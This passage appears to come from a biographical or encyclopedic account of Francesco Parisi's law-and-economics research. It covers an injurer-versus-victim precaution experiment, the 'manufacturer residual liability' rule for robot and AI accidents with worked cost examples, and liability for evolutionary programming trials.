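Each active player played ten rounds as an injurer under strict liability and ten as a victim with no right to compensation, with half playing the roles in reverse order. In every round both partners received 140 tokens, worth €1.40, and an accident would destroy 80 of the victim's. Without precautions the chance of an accident was 85%. The active player could buy up to six units of precaution, each of which lowered the chance by ten percentage points and cost more than the one before. After an accident, the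 active player either had to compensate the partner in full, as an injurer, or lost the 80 tokens directly, as a victim. The financial risk and the screens were identical in both roles.

A player who cared only about average earnings did best by choosing two units, which cost 12 tokens. That left 76 tokens on average, compared with 75 for one or three units and 72 for none or four. Because mistakes cost so little, the experiment is a poor test of whether people find the best level of care. It is a better test of whether the role matters, because a player who felt differently about harming someone than about being harmed could act on that feeling for a cent or two.

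Guerra and Parisi (2022) asked whether injurers and victims behaved alike and answered with "a qualified yes", on average. Their 2018 working paper, *Accident Aversion*, had reported that victims were more likely than injurers to invest in precautions. It seems to be a first version of the same study, since the CV lists a 2018 interview about it under the 2022 article. The published conclusion is more cautious and safer to cite.

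It still does not show that the role makes no difference. The authors did not calculate beforehand how many players they would need to detect a difference, because they had too little comparable data. The players also could not control how often they faced the risk, and they always bore the whole loss, so the experiment tested care but not activity levels or the effects of splitting the loss.

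## Liability for robots and AI (2021–2026)

In November 2021 the *Journal of Institutional Economics* published two companion papers on robot accidents online. *Liability for robots I* deals with the legal problems. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) proposed a rule called manufacturer residual liability. Careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer bears the rest. An operator is the person who uses the robot and keeps some control over it. Both papers appeared in print in 2022 and made the 2023 shortlist for the Elinor Ostrom Prize.

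The subject seems to have come to Parisi through his co-authors. His CV lists both Guerra and Daniel Pi among the former students he advised or whose dissertation committees he sat on. Guerra and Pi had already worked on the problem without him in *Tort Law for Robots* (2015). They favored a tailored negligence standard for the period when only some people use the new machines, and they saw no way to improve on the standard model for activity levels. The acknowledgments in the first of the 2021 papers also mention an early draft by Guerra and Pi alone.

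Parisi does not explain in the papers or the CV what drew him to robots, but his earlier work supplied the method. The model's cost function follows the 2014 and 2016 papers on residual liability, and Guerra and colleagues refer readers to the 2016 paper for the proof that operators and victims will take due care. Parisi may have seen adding a third party as the next step after splitting losses between two, but this is an inference.

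He spoke on the subject at a law-and-economics seminar in Amsterdam on 13 December 2022, according to the Tinbergen Institute's notice of the event, *Liability for Robots* (2022). *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter with Levi Seidel as fourth author, combines the two papers into a single analysis and keeps the rule. Only four of the 259 numbered entries in the CV's list of articles are about robots or AI: the two papers, the chapter, and a draft with the economist Barbara Luppi. A fifth entry, from 2023, extends the robot rule to other accidents.

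### Why robots are a problem for accident law

A robot has no money or freedom to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit does not change what it does. It also does not choose how careful to be on a given day, because it carries out its program. How often it errs depends on the quality of the program, which depends on what the manufacturer spent on research. Guerra and colleagues treat that spending as a durable precaution, because the manufacturer pays for it once and the precaution keeps working however often people use the robot.

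Ordinary product liability already gives manufacturers a reason to prevent malfunctions, such as a bug that makes the program behave in unintended ways. It does less to prevent design limitations, which are failures in situations the makers did not foresee. In the example from *Liability for robots I*, a self-driving car has an accident on an unusually slippery stretch of road that its software contains nothing about. The authors thought no court could call the car defective for lacking that information. More research might still have prevented the accident, for instance by enabling cars to learn about such places and warn one another.

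Aircraft autopilots, which date back to a 1909 wing leveler, show how the law has treated an older kind of robot. American courts decided early, including in a 1968 case against American Airlines, that the airline is liable when an autopilot causes an accident. The manufacturers had protected themselves with disclaimers and safety warnings, and they fought claims in court and rarely settled.

Product liability law has changed a great deal since then, but two arguments still protect autopilot manufacturers. First, a claim requires a reasonably foreseeable risk, which is hard to show once an autopilot has met the federal regulator's requirements. Second, pilots have a duty to watch the system and override it when it becomes unsafe. The second argument applies poorly to robots that outperform their users, since an operator who keeps overruling them will often make things worse.

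Guerra, Parisi and Pi wrote in 2021 that there was no general rule of liability for robot accidents. Some legislatures had addressed the question without settling it. A 2019 Tennessee statute, for example, left accidents involving automated vehicles to product liability law, common law or whatever other law applied.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, has since changed part of the law. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect if the victim would struggle to prove one.

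But the directive still requires a defect, and it provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The 2021 claim therefore still holds for accidents in which nobody was careless and nothing was defective. There may be fewer such accidents in Europe than the slippery-road example suggests, because European law asks whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that they are entitled to expect a self-driving car to cope with a slippery road.

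### Who pays

Manufacturer residual liability can accompany any of three ordinary negligence rules, which differ only when both the operator and the victim were careless:

| Operator | Victim | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | Manufacturer |
| Careless | Careful | Operator |
| Careful | Careless | Victim |
| Careless | Careless | Operator, victim or both, depending on the negligence rule |

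An operator might be careless by ignoring the robot's alerts, skipping maintenance or using a medical robot on the wrong patient. A careless operator pays for the whole loss if the victim was careful, and a careful operator pays nothing. Victims face the same choice, so both sides have good reason to take care. The manufacturer bears the remaining losses, whether or not the robot had a defect.

The rule covers only harm that results from a robot's decisions. It applies if a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumor and removes it, but not if a self-driving car hits someone because its brakes failed, since that could also have happened with a person at the wheel.

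The manufacturer is chosen to bear the residual loss because a negligence rule for manufacturers would be difficult to apply. A court can find out whether an operator ignored a warning light, but it can hardly say whether a company should have spent another million on research. A manufacturer that pays for every remaining accident has to work out for itself whether the extra research is worthwhile.

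### How much research, and at what price

The model adds the cost of research to the expected losses from accidents. Those losses are (wz/r)pL, where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim engages in activity that brings him near it, r is spending on safety research, L is the loss in an accident and p is a measure of risk that falls as people take more care. Expected losses therefore rise with either party's activity and fall with research spending.

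Take w = z = 10, p = 0.01 and L = 10,000. Expected losses are then 10,000 divided by r:

| Safety research (r) | Expected accident losses | Total | Expected losses per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 250 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 200 | 50 | 250 | 5 |

The total is lowest when research spending is 100. In general, it is lowest when wzpL/r² = 1, meaning that the last unit spent on research prevents one unit of expected loss. Under an ordinary negligence rule with careful operators, a manufacturer that cut research from 100 to 50 would save 50 and leave victims with another 100 in losses. Under manufacturer residual liability, it would bear those additional losses itself and end up 50 worse off.

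Because research is durable, more spending on it is justified for robots that people use heavily. If use doubles to 20, the best level of research rises to about 141 and the total to about 283, an increase of only 41%. Guerra and colleagues expected the operators who use robots most to adopt the safest new ones first, since those operators also save the most on their own precautions.

The manufacturer's liability also affects the price. A firm that spends 50 on research has to recover 250 from its customers, while a rival that spends 100 has to recover only 200. Up to the optimum, the safer robot is therefore cheaper, and buyers do not need to know which one is safer. Beyond that point, extra safety raises the price. A robot with 200 of research is twice as safe as the best-value one but costs 250.

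Guerra and colleagues also gave a formula for the price, wzpL/r², but it measures the liability saved by the last unit of research, not the cost of supplying another robot. The argument from total cost is more convincing.

Operators still have a reason to overuse the robot. Like the careful lorry driver under negligence, a careful operator will use it for an extra hour that is worth only 6 to him, although it adds 10 to expected losses. The paper's solution is a usage fee of (z/r)pL, which is 10 in the example. The manufacturer can charge it because robots can record their own mileage or number of operations. The operator then gives up the extra hour, and ten units of use bring in 100, which equals the manufacturer's expected liability. A rival whose robot was half as safe would have to charge 20, so manufacturers still have a reason to do research even though they can pass on the cost.

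This is also why Guerra and colleagues preferred to start with the manufacturer, which can measure use and charge for it. Operators cannot see how good the software is, so they could not easily pass a loss back to the manufacturer.

The rule also changes who gathers evidence. A victim who can expect payment anyway has little reason to prove that the operator was careless, but the manufacturer has a strong reason to do so and can build a black box or a decision log into the machine. Guerra and colleagues regarded this as an improvement on ordinary accidents. They did not discuss the drawback that the manufacturer would design the log and also gain when it shows someone else at fault.

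### Limits and rival proposals

The model assumes a human operator, although the operator's role can be as small as maintaining the robot or keeping it out of dangerous weather. A company that runs driverless taxis might qualify as an operator. Where no operator has any control, the rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defense if the victim was careless.

The rule's larger gap is that it does little to limit victims' activity. A passenger in a self-driving taxi pays a fare that can include the usage fee, but a careful pedestrian pays nothing and, like the cyclist under strict liability, has no reason to stay away. Guerra and colleagues accepted this drawback and called the result second best. They assumed that research and operators' use affect the number of accidents more than victims' activity does, and said that a different allocation might be better where that assumption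 fails.

Old robots can also cause harm. A manufacturer that remains liable for them has reason to offer free upgrades, set expiry dates or lease its machines so it can replace them. A bankrupt manufacturer has no such reason, just as an injurer without money has little reason to take care. For those cases, the authors suggested treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself, or inspecting robots periodically and banning the dangerous ones.

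Parisi extended the rule in 2023 to other third parties that control a risk, such as the owner of a toll road or a swimming pool. If two careful swimmers collide, the pool's owner pays for the harm and so has a reason to improve the layout and supervision beyond what negligence law requires. The rule suits a pool better than a street because both swimmers pay to enter, so the entrance fee can limit the victim's activity as well as the injurer's.

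Steven Shavell, whose model of care and activity had drawn Parisi into the field, proposed a different solution in 2020. As Guerra and colleagues describe it, liability for automated vehicles would be strict, but the damages would go to the state. Victims would then have a reason to limit their own exposure, which manufacturer residual liability does not give them.

Guerra and colleagues replied that victims would go uncompensated and would have no reason to sue, the same objections Parisi and his co-authors had raised to a similar rule in 2016. The objection about compensation concerns fairness, and insurance could partly address it. The objection about suing is weaker for car crashes, which the police often record anyway, than for a surgical robot's harmful decision, which only the patient may notice.

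Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, saw less need for a new rule. He modeled the transition period, when automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, and found that several familiar negligence rules for precautions and product safety can handle it efficiently. Guerra and colleagues noted that his solution also requires legal reforms and a new understanding of fault, and considered their own rule simpler and more workable.

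They did not compare the two in a common model, so this is a judgment rather than a result, based on how hard it is for courts to decide how much research was enough. Talley's question is also partly different, because the 2021 model leaves out victims who use robots themselves. Nobody has yet observed manufacturer residual liability in practice, and Guerra and colleagues described their claims about its effects as theoretical conjectures.

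### Programs that learn by trial and error

In the 2021 model, a manufacturer pays for research that makes robots safer. In *The Economics of Evolutionary Programming*, Luppi and Parisi considered research that can itself hurt people. In evolutionary programming, software generates random variations of a program, tests them and keeps the best. Some of the testing may happen in real use, such as on the road. A bad variation may cause a single accident before the manufacturer discards it, while a good one improves every later use of the program.

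A firm weighs these effects correctly only if it both pays for the accidents and earns the value of the improvements. If it earns the value without paying for accidents, it tests too much. If it doesn't earn the value, it has nothing to gain from testing and tests too little, whether or not it pays for accidents.

Patents are the usual way for a firm to earn the value of an invention, but they suit this process poorly because most variations are too small or too close to the existing program to qualify, and the program may have changed again before the firm can file. In that situation, Luppi and Parisi thought that limiting liability might be a second-best solution.

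Suppose each trial costs 10 to run and causes expected harm of 60. A trial is worth running if its lasting benefit exceeds 70. A firm that pays for all the harm but captures only half of the benefit will run it only if the benefit exceeds 140. Halving the firm's liability lowers that threshold to 80, and making the firm pay about 42% of the harm lowers it to 70, the right level. The share has to fall below half because the firm still pays the whole running cost. Abolishing liability would lower the threshold to 20, which is much too low.

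The draft gives the expected value of n trials as pⁿR(n) − n(1 − p)γH − C(n), where p is the chance that a variation is an improvement, R is the lasting reward, γ is the chance of harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the running cost. This formula is flawed because it multiplies the reward by pⁿ, the chance that all n trials succeed. If p is 10%, pⁿ falls to 1% with two trials, although the chance of finding at least one improvement rises to 19%. With a fixed reward, the formula implies that it is best never to test. The appendix also states the condition for stopping differently from the main text.

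These errors affect any calculation of the best number of trials. They do not undermine the main conclusion, because a firm that bears every cost and receives every benefit will choose the number that is best for society, whatever the exact formula. Luppi and Parisi presented the draft at a 2025 conference, and Parisi's 2026 CV lists it as under review.

Limited liability conflicts only in some cases with the 2021 rule that makes the manufacturer pay for every remaining accident. When a firm can capture the full value of its improvements, there is no conflict, because Luppi and Parisi also favored full liability in that case. When it cannot, the effect of limiting liability depends on the source of the harm. Liability for ordinary accidents rewards research, since a safer robot causes fewer of them, so limiting it would weaken the incentive that the 2021 rule was meant to create. Limiting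 liability for accidents during trials encourages research, because that liability works like a tax on it.

The two proposals are therefore compatible if the limit covers only harm from trials. In practice, that harm would be hard to separate from other harm, because a car testing a new variation on a public road is also making an ordinary journey. Luppi and Parisi wanted the people exposed to such tests to agree to them in return for payment, which is possible for the car's owner but not for a passing cyclist. They also acknowledged that it is difficult to trace an accident to a particular variation, and proposed that developers keep intelligible records of every change.
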